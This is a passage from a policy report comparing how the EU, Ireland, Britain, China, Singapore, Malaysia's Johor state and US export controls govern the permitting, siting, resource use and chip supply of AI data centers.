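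The European Commission has responded mainly by defending the existing system and trying to make it faster. Its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) calls assessments essential safeguards that provide a high level of protection, but says that data center permits in Europe take too long. It gives no average permitting time and does not discuss AI's particular effects. To address cumulative effects, the Commission later proposed that governments assess whole zones for data centers before any builder applies.

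### A faster assessment

The proposed regulation would set common deadlines without directly amending the assessment directives, as Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) explain. It names data centers and AI gigafactories among its strategic sectors, which would get three further advantages. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) lists them:

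- Authorities would treat the projects as being in the public interest, and could treat that interest as overriding when they apply the nature and water laws.
- If an authority missed a deadline for an intermediate step, the step would count as approved.
- Courts would handle disputes over the projects by the fastest procedure that national law offers.

Environmental groups describe these provisions as a way around nature protection, and BirdWatch Ireland said the law would "gut the protections for birds", according to The Irish Times' *New EU law to speed up construction of data centres* (2026). Exceptions in the annex weaken the provisions. Automatic approval would not apply to projects that need an environmental impact assessment, to the final permit, or in countries whose law has no principle of automatic approval, so the largest data centers would benefit least. Projects would still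 have to meet all the conditions of the nature laws, including the search for alternatives, though the presumption of public interest would make one condition easier to meet.

On November 25, 2026, the European Parliament voted 367 to 268 to adopt its position on a regulation to speed up environmental assessments, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*. Parliament wants to limit the whole assessment to 300 days, plus up to 60 more for unusually large or complex projects. The limit would not include the time a builder needs to write its environmental report, according to TASR's *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*. If that report required a year of wildlife surveys, the process could still take about 22 months.

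Authorities would have 45 days for screening, and the public would have at least 30 days to comment. The Commission had proposed a maximum of 90 days for consultation. Ioannis Agapakis, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, told Schmidt and Joyner that shorter consultations could make people miss their chance to point out serious problems. Parliament did protect opponents in one respect, by deleting a proposal that would have let member states bar court arguments that nobody had raised during the administrative review. The new American permitting law has a similar restriction, allowing NEPA claims only from people who commented.

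The lead member of Parliament's environment committee had wanted to drop the category of strategic projects, and the environmental group ECOS supported this in *Better, faster, stronger* (2026). ECOS also asked for cumulative assessment whenever a builder changes a project, which would matter for data centers because they often expand in phases. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*, the Commission replied that giving every project the same speed was unrealistic and would endanger the truly strategic ones. The category remained in the proposal after the vote.

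Deadlines may not fix the cause of the delays. The German conservation group Nabu argues that the law does nothing about understaffed authorities and paper files. The Commission's own proposal also describes the shortage of staff and digital systems as a significant hurdle. Parliament would make governments assess and publish their authorities' staffing needs within a year, but this requirement would not fund more staff. Member states set their position in September 2026, and the European Environmental Bureau expects a final deal in early 2027 (*Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help*, 2026).

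### Acceleration zones and gigafactories

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Europe now has a small share of the world's AI compute. The act would require every member state where companies are building data centers to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law's entry into force.

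| Decision | Who would make it | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a zone | Member state | It must consider grid capacity, heat reuse and previously developed land |
| General permits in the zone | Member state | One baseline permit for the whole zone |
| Permits for a particular facility | National or local authority | A limit of 12 months from a complete application |
| Grid connection | Grid operator, under national rules | Grid plans must take account of the zone's future demand |
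| Status as an EU strategic project | European Commission | Open to projects that meet two of five criteria |

The baseline permit is the main innovation. Before issuing it, a government would have to assess the effects of building data centers across the zone and complete any environmental assessment the law requires. Later builders would need further permits only for activities the baseline did not cover. This could handle cumulative effects better than separate reviews, because officials would consider the water and power needs of the whole zone at once. But the public would have less to contest when a particular company applied, as in American counties where data centers are a by-right use.

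The timing of public involvement therefore matters more. Parliament's two lead negotiators want governments to inform communities before choosing zones and to ensure that those communities benefit directly, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission's text requires governments to coordinate with local authorities and grid operators when choosing zones.

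Environmental law would continue to apply inside the zones. A government that set sustainability requirements would have to use the indicators from the EU reporting scheme and prevent companies from reserving land or power on speculation. To become a strategic project, a data center would have to meet two criteria from a list that includes serving public services, having highly sustainable features, supporting the grid and using European chips. The Commission could withdraw the status from a project that no longer qualified. The status would help a project get public funding, but national and local authorities would still issue its permits.

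Outside the zones, the target is to issue all permits within 18 months by 2030, according to Mondaq's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*. Neither limit guarantees electricity, because the baseline permit excludes grid connections. Diego Solier, one of the two negotiators, said projects had stalled for lack of grid-connection permits, according to Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy*. He wants authorities to rank applications by what each project contributes rather than by who applied first. If a grid connection takes four years, cutting the permit time from 18 months to 12 will not open a site any sooner.

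As of early December 2026, Parliament was still amending the act. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption, so the first zones are unlikely before 2028.

AI gigafactories are planned computing centers, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, that companies and governments are to finance together. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, decides which projects get EU support. It has no power over land use, so a winning consortium still needs local planning permission, an environmental assessment where the law requires one, and a grid connection. Under the two pending laws, a gigafactory would count as a strategic project for environmental assessment, and one in an acceleration zone could also use the baseline permit.

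### Ireland's grid rules

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Urban homes used 18% in 2024. Most of the data centers are around Dublin, where American technology companies have their European headquarters and the grid is congested.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to judge data center applications by location, ability to generate power on site and willingness to cut demand when supply was short. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then indicated that new data centers in the Dublin area were unlikely to get grid connections before 2028. Builders without a connection had little reason to seek planning permission, even though no legislature had voted for a moratorium.

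Demand kept growing despite the halt, because companies with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. Data centers' share of electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Some builders turned to the gas network and planned to generate their own power, which avoided the congested grid but added emissions.

The regulator replaced this policy in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests from the grid. The plant must be dispatchable, meaning its operator can turn it on when needed, and must take part in the wholesale market so it can supply other customers when the grid is short. After a six-year transition period, the data center must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. Grid operators can still consider whether the local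 network has room.

A 100 MW data center would need 100 MW of generators or batteries. If it ran at an average of 70% of capacity, it would use about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year, and 80% of that is about 490,000. Generating those 490,000 megawatt-hours would take about 190 MW of wind turbines, if they averaged 30% of their maximum output. Besides building the data center, the company would have to pay for a power plant and contract for a fairly large wind farm.

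These rules protect other customers from the kind of generation shortage that PJM faces in the United States. They also reopen grid connections to companies that can afford to comply. Their environmental effect is less certain, because the cheapest plant that can run through several windless days is usually gas-fired. The renewable quota is annual, so a data center could meet it while burning gas on calm winter evenings.

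Ireland could act faster than the states in PJM partly because one regulator oversees both its grid and its retail supply, whereas in the United States FERC and the states split that oversight.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones and national planning route

Local councils in Britain decide most applications to build data centers. Since 2024, the government has tried to speed up these projects by giving them national status, help getting power and a way to get approval without going through the council.

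In September 2024, the British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside power and water systems. Operators get closer contact with the security services and government help in an emergency. The designation also supports a builder's argument that a project serves a national need, but it does not grant planning permission.

The British government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 as areas where it helps data centers with planning and electricity. It asked for sites that could get at least 500 MW of power by 2030. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, on land belonging to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and later ones include sites in northeast England, Wales and Scotland. In November 2025, the government promised cheaper electricity for data centers in zones in Scotland and northern England, where wind farms often produce more power than the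 grid can carry south. It also planned to move zone projects ahead in the connection queue. An earlier connection may help them more than faster planning, but other users could wait longer.

A zone does not replace planning permission either. In England, a large data center can get permission in three ways. The council can grant it. If the council refuses and the builder appeals, a minister can take over the appeal and decide it. Since January 2026, a builder can also ask the government to treat the project as nationally significant. If the government agrees, a minister decides instead of the council, which can still comment. Planning inspectors have six months to examine the project and three more to report, and the minister then has three months to decide. Scotland and Wales control their own planning systems, so this route is not available for the zones there.

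The national route can take longer than applying to a willing council, because the examination and decision alone can take a year, after months of preparation and consultation. But it offers more certainty where the council is hostile, and a single consent can also cover related works.

### The approval at Iver

The developer Greystoke wanted to build a 90 MW data center on a former landfill beside the M25 motorway in Iver, a village in Buckinghamshire. The site is in the Green Belt, a ring of protected land around London. The council refused permission in 2024. Greystoke appealed, and Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, took over the appeal and approved the project in July 2025.

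The government had decided at the screening stage that the data center did not need a full environmental impact assessment. Britain kept the EU's assessment system after leaving, so the test was whether it was likely to have significant environmental effects. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan went to court, arguing that the government had approved a large user of electricity and water without properly examining its effects on the climate and local resources.

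In January 2026, the government conceded that the approval was unlawful and that the court should quash it. The government had relied on measures to limit the project's environmental effects when it decided against a full assessment, but had not made sure that the permission required the developer, Greystoke, to carry them out.

Six months after winning approval, Greystoke therefore still could not safely build under it. When a court quashes such an approval, the minister must decide the appeal again, which adds months, and more if the developer first has to prepare a full assessment. If the government had required one when the appeal began in 2024, the developer could have done much of the work during the planning inquiry. The challenge caused such a long delay because English courts can cancel a permission based on a flawed assessment. Under the American law of December 2026, a NEPA claim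 over a similar flaw would send the study back for correction while construction continued.

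## State allocation of data centers in China, Singapore and Malaysia

American and European authorities mostly judge a data center when a company applies to build it. China and Singapore decide earlier how much capacity they want and where it should go, and builders then compete for a share. The Malaysian state of Johor became a major data center hub after neighboring Singapore halted new projects. Johor checks each project's water and power supply before the builder can apply for planning permission, but it has no published limit on total capacity.

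### China's hubs and quotas

In 2021, China's central government published a plan for national computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, partly to prevent a building rush that would unbalance supply and demand. The program became known as "Eastern Data, Western Computing". In 2022, 80% of China's computing power was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy in the west, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

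Four of the plan's eight hubs, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, are far from the big coastal cities. The other four are the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu-Chongqing. Within the hubs, the government designated ten clusters where companies should build, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, leads the program with other ministries. Their 2024 action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, says new large data centers should go first to the clusters and the hubs should receive at least 60% of new computing power by the end of 2025. It also says cities should not, "in principle", plan more large data centers if the ones open for at least a year have filled less than half their racks.

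Provinces and cities apply these targets and can add their own quotas. In 2021, Shanghai invited proposals for a first batch of about 30,000 racks of 6 kilowatts each, or 180 MW, according to a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2021). The city gave priority to data centers serving finance, trade, shipping and science. Beijing's plan for 2021 to 2023, *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案*, controlled the total volume of data centers by closing outdated sites, merging small ones and upgrading inefficient ones, while allowing new sites for AI.

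Under national rules from 2023, a project that fits the plan still needs an energy-saving review if it will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough to run fewer than six racks of AI chips. The builder submits a report on the project's expected energy use, and construction cannot start until officials approve it. Provincial authorities review the largest projects. Since September 2025, the review has also covered carbon emissions. It mainly considers efficiency and the area's energy targets, not the noise and other effects on neighbors that an environmental review covers.

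China sets efficiency ceilings using power usage effectiveness, the ratio behind the EU's planned energy labels. The 2024 plan called for a national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. The ceiling is stricter for data centers in the hubs, at 1.20 to 1.25, according to BestHub, a technology site. In Beijing, the limit is 1.35 for existing sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. The city's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案* prioritizes sites above the limit for monitoring and offers them money to upgrade. China also checks efficiency after a site opens. Under a 2024 industry ministry handbook, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*, operators first inspect themselves. The handbook also explains how to calculate the ratio from measurements.

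The state also influences which chips the sites use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told operators of new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and the government did not publish the guidance, so it is unclear whether cheap land or a loan from a state bank counts as state funding. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (2026) describes a later draft plan for state telecom companies to build a national AI network in the eight hubs with Huawei chips. Such rules give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, but they make it harder to fill server racks while US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips.

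### Empty racks in the west

China measures how full a data center is by dividing the racks in use by the total number of racks. A rack counts as used even if its servers do little work. Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's account of a center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city, where fewer than half of the racks were in use and the installed servers ran at below 30% of capacity. The center was therefore using less than 15% of its potential computing power (0.5 × 0.3).

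That is one site, but low use appears to be common across China. BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* reports that many of the country's more than 7,000 licensed data centers have utilization rates of 20 to 30%. No public dataset gives the rate for every western data center.

The hub program has also moved less computing west than its name suggests. Over 80% of China's AI computing capacity was in the eight hubs in March 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), but the hubs include the regions around the richest eastern cities. In a 2025 ranking of provinces by a government research institute, the top three were Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all in the east, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

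The NDRC justified the program by saying that electricity can be 70% of a data center's operating costs. But ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW AI facility over three years, including chips and construction, so cheap power in western China saves a builder little. Skilled technicians are also scarce there, and many eastern companies do not want to send their work so far away.

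Local governments still had reason to build, since construction brought immediate investment and officials hoped technology companies would follow. The central government had put 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) into the program by August 2024, which drew total investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to the Jamestown Foundation. But the half-empty western center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. A poor region that borrowed to build a similar center could end up with debt and few permanent jobs.

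China's planning agency, the NDRC, has since tightened control. Companies and local governments scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. The NDRC banned small computing centers funded by local authorities and began requiring evidence of demand, such as purchase contracts. A national platform meant to help send work to idle sites now monitors 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity, or 73%. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

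Rising demand may fill some of them anyway. China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) quotes an official in Hami, a city in Xinjiang, who said companies had been visiting almost every day since March. Hami is outside the eight hubs, so some of the new demand is going to places that planners did not choose.

### What residents of a Chinese hub can see

Residents can often read the plan for their region. Chongqing released a draft of its computing plan for public comment in September 2025 and published the final version in June 2026. The draft set a target of 110,000 petaflops of AI computing that the city could direct to users by 2027. The final plan lowered this to 100,000 and cut the target for AI applications from 200 to 100. The documents do not show whether public comments caused these changes.

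These plans are much less useful to someone who lives beside a proposed site, because they give citywide totals rather than the water use or noise of a particular building. Chinese law lets people challenge an official decision that affects their rights, such as a permit for a specific project, but they cannot sue directly to overturn a general plan. By the time a resident has a permit to challenge, the government has already decided that the area should host data centers.

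### Singapore's halt and the bidding rounds

Singapore's government paused the release of state land for data centers and new data center development on existing state land. It had approved data centers faster than it wanted to supply them with land and power. In the five years before the pause became public, it approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of capacity on state industrial land, up from 307 MW in the previous five years. Trade minister Chan Chun Sing reported the pause and these figures in a written reply to a parliamentary question (2021).

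The government told the industry about the pause in 2019, and Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium* reports that it first did so privately. Chan explained the pause publicly in February 2021. Singapore stopped accepting new projects well before it clearly told the public, whereas New York announced its pause on the day it began.

Builders with approval could continue during the halt, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. The next trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, announced the end of the halt in another written answer in January 2022. Since then, Singapore has allocated new capacity mainly through competitions run by the Economic Development Board (EDB), which promotes investment, and the agency that regulates digital media and communications.

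| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 20, 2022 | December 1, 2025 |
| Winners announced | July 14, 2023 | August 21, 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | A plan to reduce emissions | At least half of the site's power |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

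EDB (2022) also judged the pilot bids on how they would benefit Singapore's international connections and economy. A company could promise a new undersea cable or a research center along with the data center. The second round kept this approach, and EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) says officials would assess applications "holistically". Each round drew more than 20 proposals and had four winners. The official announcements give the criteria and the winners, but no weights or scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether a losing bid was less efficient or just promised less investment.

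In the second and latest round, each of the four winners provisionally received 50 MW, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four will build on Jurong Island, an industrial island where Singapore is developing a low-carbon data center park. EDB will consider another round in 18 to 24 months, between February and August 2028. A company with an unusually valuable proposal can also negotiate through a separate program, the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. The announcement lists no fixed capacity or detailed criteria for that program.

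The allocations are small for AI, since all 200 MW would supply less than a sixth of Colossus 2's IT power. Turning an allocation into a working data center also takes a long time. Equinix won 20 MW in the pilot round and expected to open its building in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024). That is about four and a half years after the call for proposals, including one year for the competition.

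The second competition took less than nine months, but companies had to register their interest by December 5, 2025, four days after the launch. Such a short deadline favors companies that already have staff in Singapore and are in touch with officials.

### Johor's vetting committee

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. It had almost no data center capacity in 2020 and about 397 MW in 2024, roughly 80% of Malaysia's total, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research organization that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. In November 2024, Malay Mail (2024) put Johor's capacity at 1.3 GW. The Malay Mail figure matches AMRO's total for operating and future sites, so it probably includes data centers that companies had not yet built.

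Johor set up a committee of 20 state and federal agencies in April 2024 to vet projects. Only builders whose projects pass can apply to the local authority for planning permission, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*. The committee checks whether the site is suitable and has enough water and power, and how efficiently the data center will use them.

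Between June and October 2024, the committee rejected four of 14 applications, or 29%. Its vice-chairman said some of the companies had chosen sites without adequate utilities. AMRO attributes the rejections mainly to applicants' failure to show that they would use resources sustainably. Fourteen applications over five months are too few to establish a normal rejection rate, and Johor has not regularly published newer figures.

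The committee can also approve a project with less water than requested. For the 19 data centers operating in November 2026, the state approved 21.3 million liters a day, 29% of the 73.1 million requested. The approved amount is 1.05% of the treated water Johor produces. Nine of the 19 use cooling methods that save water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*. The others may have to use treated wastewater.

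Johor limits data centers to 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by their computers, the same standard as Singapore, according to Malay Mail's *How Johor vets data centres* (2026). At that limit, a data center whose computers draw 100 MW all day could use up to 4.3 million liters of water a day. Cooling the chips directly with liquid can reduce the rate to between 0.05 and 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, or at most about 0.5 million liters a day for the same site.

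The state's 1% figure is for current use. Johor's planned capacity is about 7,000 MW, eight times the current level, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report. If companies built all of it and every site ran at full load and used water at the limit, data centers would need about 302 million liters a day, or 15% of the treated water Johor produces today. With direct liquid cooling, they would need between 8 and 34 million liters a day.

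In November 2025, Johor said it would stop approving "Tier 1 and Tier 2" data centers, which officials said could each use 50 million liters of water a day. That is more than twice the daily water use the state has approved for all 19 operating sites, so it can't be typical. The tiers are also a poor guide to water use, because the industry's standard tiers are based on how much backup equipment a site has. A direct limit on water use would have been clearer.

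New projects must also show where their electricity will come from. By December 2024, data centers across Malaysia had requested more than 11,000 MW, equal to about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in early 2026 that the federal government had been turning away data centers unrelated to AI for about two years, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*.

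Mohd Fadhil Md Din, a professor at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, argues that officials should assess whole areas and clusters rather than each project separately. Malay Mail's *Cooling towers, not taps* (2026) reports his warning that supplies that seem sufficient now could fall short in extreme weather. Johor vets projects one at a time, so it can miss cumulative effects, which New York is studying statewide. Singapore limits these effects by fixing the total capacity of each allocation round.

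Johari, a federal minister, raised similar worries in October 2026, telling parliament that states sometimes approved data centers without considering the available water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). A federal task force had approved 27 projects by then, 16 of them in Johor.

Johor officials say that six dams with falling water levels do not supply any of the state's 19 operating data centers, which all get their water from plants on the Johor River. But pollution in that river disrupted the water supply of almost 800,000 people in November 2025, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. Data centers did not cause the pollution, but they compete with households for the river's water. The state plans six new or expanded treatment plants that would add 1,048 million liters a day, including 210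 million from projects already under way.

### Did Singapore's halt move construction to Johor?

Reuters calls Johor the overwhelming beneficiary of Singapore's halt and puts the gain at $35 billion. The dates fit this account, since Singapore stopped accepting projects in 2019, Johor had almost no capacity in 2020, and large data centers opened there over the next four years.

Johor's early capacity was also close to what Singapore might have approved without the halt. Before the halt, Singapore approved an average of 154 MW a year (768 ÷ 5). Three more years at that rate would have added about 460 MW, compared with the 397 MW operating in Johor by 2024. This comparison is rough, because shortages of land or power might have reduced Singapore's approvals even without a formal halt.

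Construction also continued in Singapore. Gan put the country's capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021, and EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third* put it at 1,400 MW in May 2024. Most of this growth probably came from projects approved before the halt, since the pilot winners had not had time to build much. The combined capacity of Singapore and Johor grew from about 1,000 MW to about 1,800 MW despite the halt.

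Displacement from Singapore cannot explain most of what companies now plan to build in Malaysia. At its earlier rate, Singapore would take 45 years to approve 7,000 MW. AMRO lists Malaysia's other attractions, including cheap electricity, low earthquake risk, nearness to Singapore's undersea cables and neutrality between the United States and China. Global demand for AI computing also grew sharply after Singapore's halt ended.

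The small bidding rounds probably still push large projects out of Singapore. AMRO notes that Singapore's terms may suit companies that rent space to many customers but are less practical for the biggest cloud companies. A company that wants 300 MW on one site cannot get it from a 200 MW round divided among four winners. The government partly accepts that large projects will go elsewhere. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023) praised the winners for linking their Singapore sites with data centers abroad.

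Johor's own limits may now move some projects further away. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that Thailand was receiving more inquiries. But inquiries are weaker evidence than construction, and the analyst also said Johor remained among the most stable places to build.

### Speed, disclosure and appeal

Singapore makes builders wait longest for a chance to apply, but the dates of its steps are the easiest to establish. Its second call for proposals came 29 months after the first awards. Johor accepts applications continuously, and its growth from almost nothing to 397 MW in four years shows that companies could build there quickly, but it does not publish how long its committee takes to review applications. China does not publish comparable times for individual projects either, and some of its sites are idle, so a finished building there is not necessarily a running AI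 facility.

| | China | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capacity | National targets and some city quotas | A fixed amount in each round | No published total |
| What the public can see | Regional plans and efficiency targets | Criteria, winners and megawatts | Total water use and some rejections |
| Whether neighbors can appeal | They can challenge a project decision but not sue directly over a general plan | No appeal under planning law, though courts can review legality | Only in some cases |

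In Singapore, a builder refused planning permission can appeal to a minister, but neighbors cannot appeal an approval. A losing bidder could ask a court to review whether officials acted lawfully, but the court would not decide whose proposal was best. Malaysian planning law generally lets neighboring landowners object only where no adopted local plan covers the area, and those who object can then appeal to a state board. There is little public evidence that anyone has used these routes against a data center in any of the three countries.

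Residents in Johor have protested and negotiated instead. In February 2026, people in Iskandar Puteri demonstrated against a 300 MW complex that the Chinese company ZDATA was building near their homes. One of them, Ramli Paiman, lives about 150 meters from the construction site and leads a residents' committee that is negotiating with the state and the companies. The committee wants compensation for medical bills and higher electricity costs, which residents blame on dust from the site. The land developer has set up two free car washes.

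## Conditions attached to exported chips and campuses in the Gulf

The United States supervises AI data centers abroad mainly by controlling their supply of American chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses the exports and sets the conditions. In 2026 it loosened the controls for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and tightened them for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

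### From application to inspection

Whether a chip needs an export license depends on its performance, its destination and the company that will use it. Before November 2026, the United States required licenses for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required them for companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, even when the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the second requirement still applied.

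If a Saudi company wants 10,000 Nvidia chips, the exporter applies to BIS, naming the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS consults other departments, then refuses the application, approves it or approves it with conditions. The process can take months and is often delayed, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

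US law generally keeps individual licenses confidential. The fullest public account of what Washington wants from a foreign data center is therefore a program that BIS created in October 2024, the data center validated end-user program. A data center that BIS had approved once could receive chips without a new license for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the terms:

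- **Application.** The company had to list its current and potential customers and describe its physical security, cybersecurity, staff access and suppliers. Its government had to assure the United States that the chips would be safe and secure.
- **Users.** BIS could require the company to keep out people working for countries of concern, or to limit the computing power it provided to them.
- **Resale.** The company could move chips only between its own approved sites in the country. Sending them abroad needed separate permission.
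- **Reporting.** Every six months, the company had to report its inventory of chips, its customers and what they used the computers for.
- **Inspection and withdrawal.** The company had to let US officials review its records on site. BIS could change, suspend or revoke the approval, though chips already installed would keep working.

This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because BIS could question the operator, judge its answers and impose a consequence. But BIS is an American agency looking mainly for security risks to the United States. The reports went to BIS and not to the public, so a neighbor worried about water use would have learned nothing from them.

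BIS abolished the data center program in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies that need permission must now use individual licenses or special arrangements such as the one for the UAE.

BIS has also published conditions for sales to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The presumption of refusal remained for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting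 a license for H200s at a site in Shanghai than at one in Kuala Lumpur.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits for most other countries. It also created "universal" and "national" versions of validated end-user status, as the exporters' notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) describes. An American cloud company with universal status could have built in many countries under one authorization, but with no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group.

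The Trump administration announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it did not rescind the rule. A year later, GAO concluded that the announcement was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. Companies therefore had to decide whether to comply despite the announcement.

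BIS also considered a replacement based on the size of each purchase. Under a draft that Bloomberg described in March 2026, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received a simplified review. A company that wanted more than 200,000 in one country would have needed the host government to make security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, according to TrendForce. The administration withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University.

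### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule now in force, took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally repeals the diffusion rule and deals with a gap in the earlier controls, under which a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent the same chip in a third country.

Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know that the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800,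 and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. By Nvidia's published speeds, it equals about 200 GB300s, which would fill fewer than three racks.

Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. The exporter must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and who owns them. If the data center will not provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use.

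The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts providing more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license, even one that had no part in the original export (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Operators that were already doing this have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

The rule targets arrangements like ByteDance's use of 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia. If those chips are at least as fast as H100s, they total at least 47 times the threshold. The rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, so ByteDance's Malaysian partner could, after filing a report, keep providing chips used only to recommend videos. It would need a license to provide chips for training a language model.

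BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a license, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies based in the United States are exempt in these five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore faces a license review that an American competitor in Malaysia can avoid.

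The legal basis for controlling remote use of chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the agency authority over remote use. That support suggests BIS once thought it needed a new law. But a foreign operator that successfully challenged BIS's authority in court might still lose access to future chips, so many will probably comply.

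### Checking where chips are

License conditions are hard to enforce if BIS cannot tell whether a chip has moved. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report any chips found in the wrong place. This bill and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

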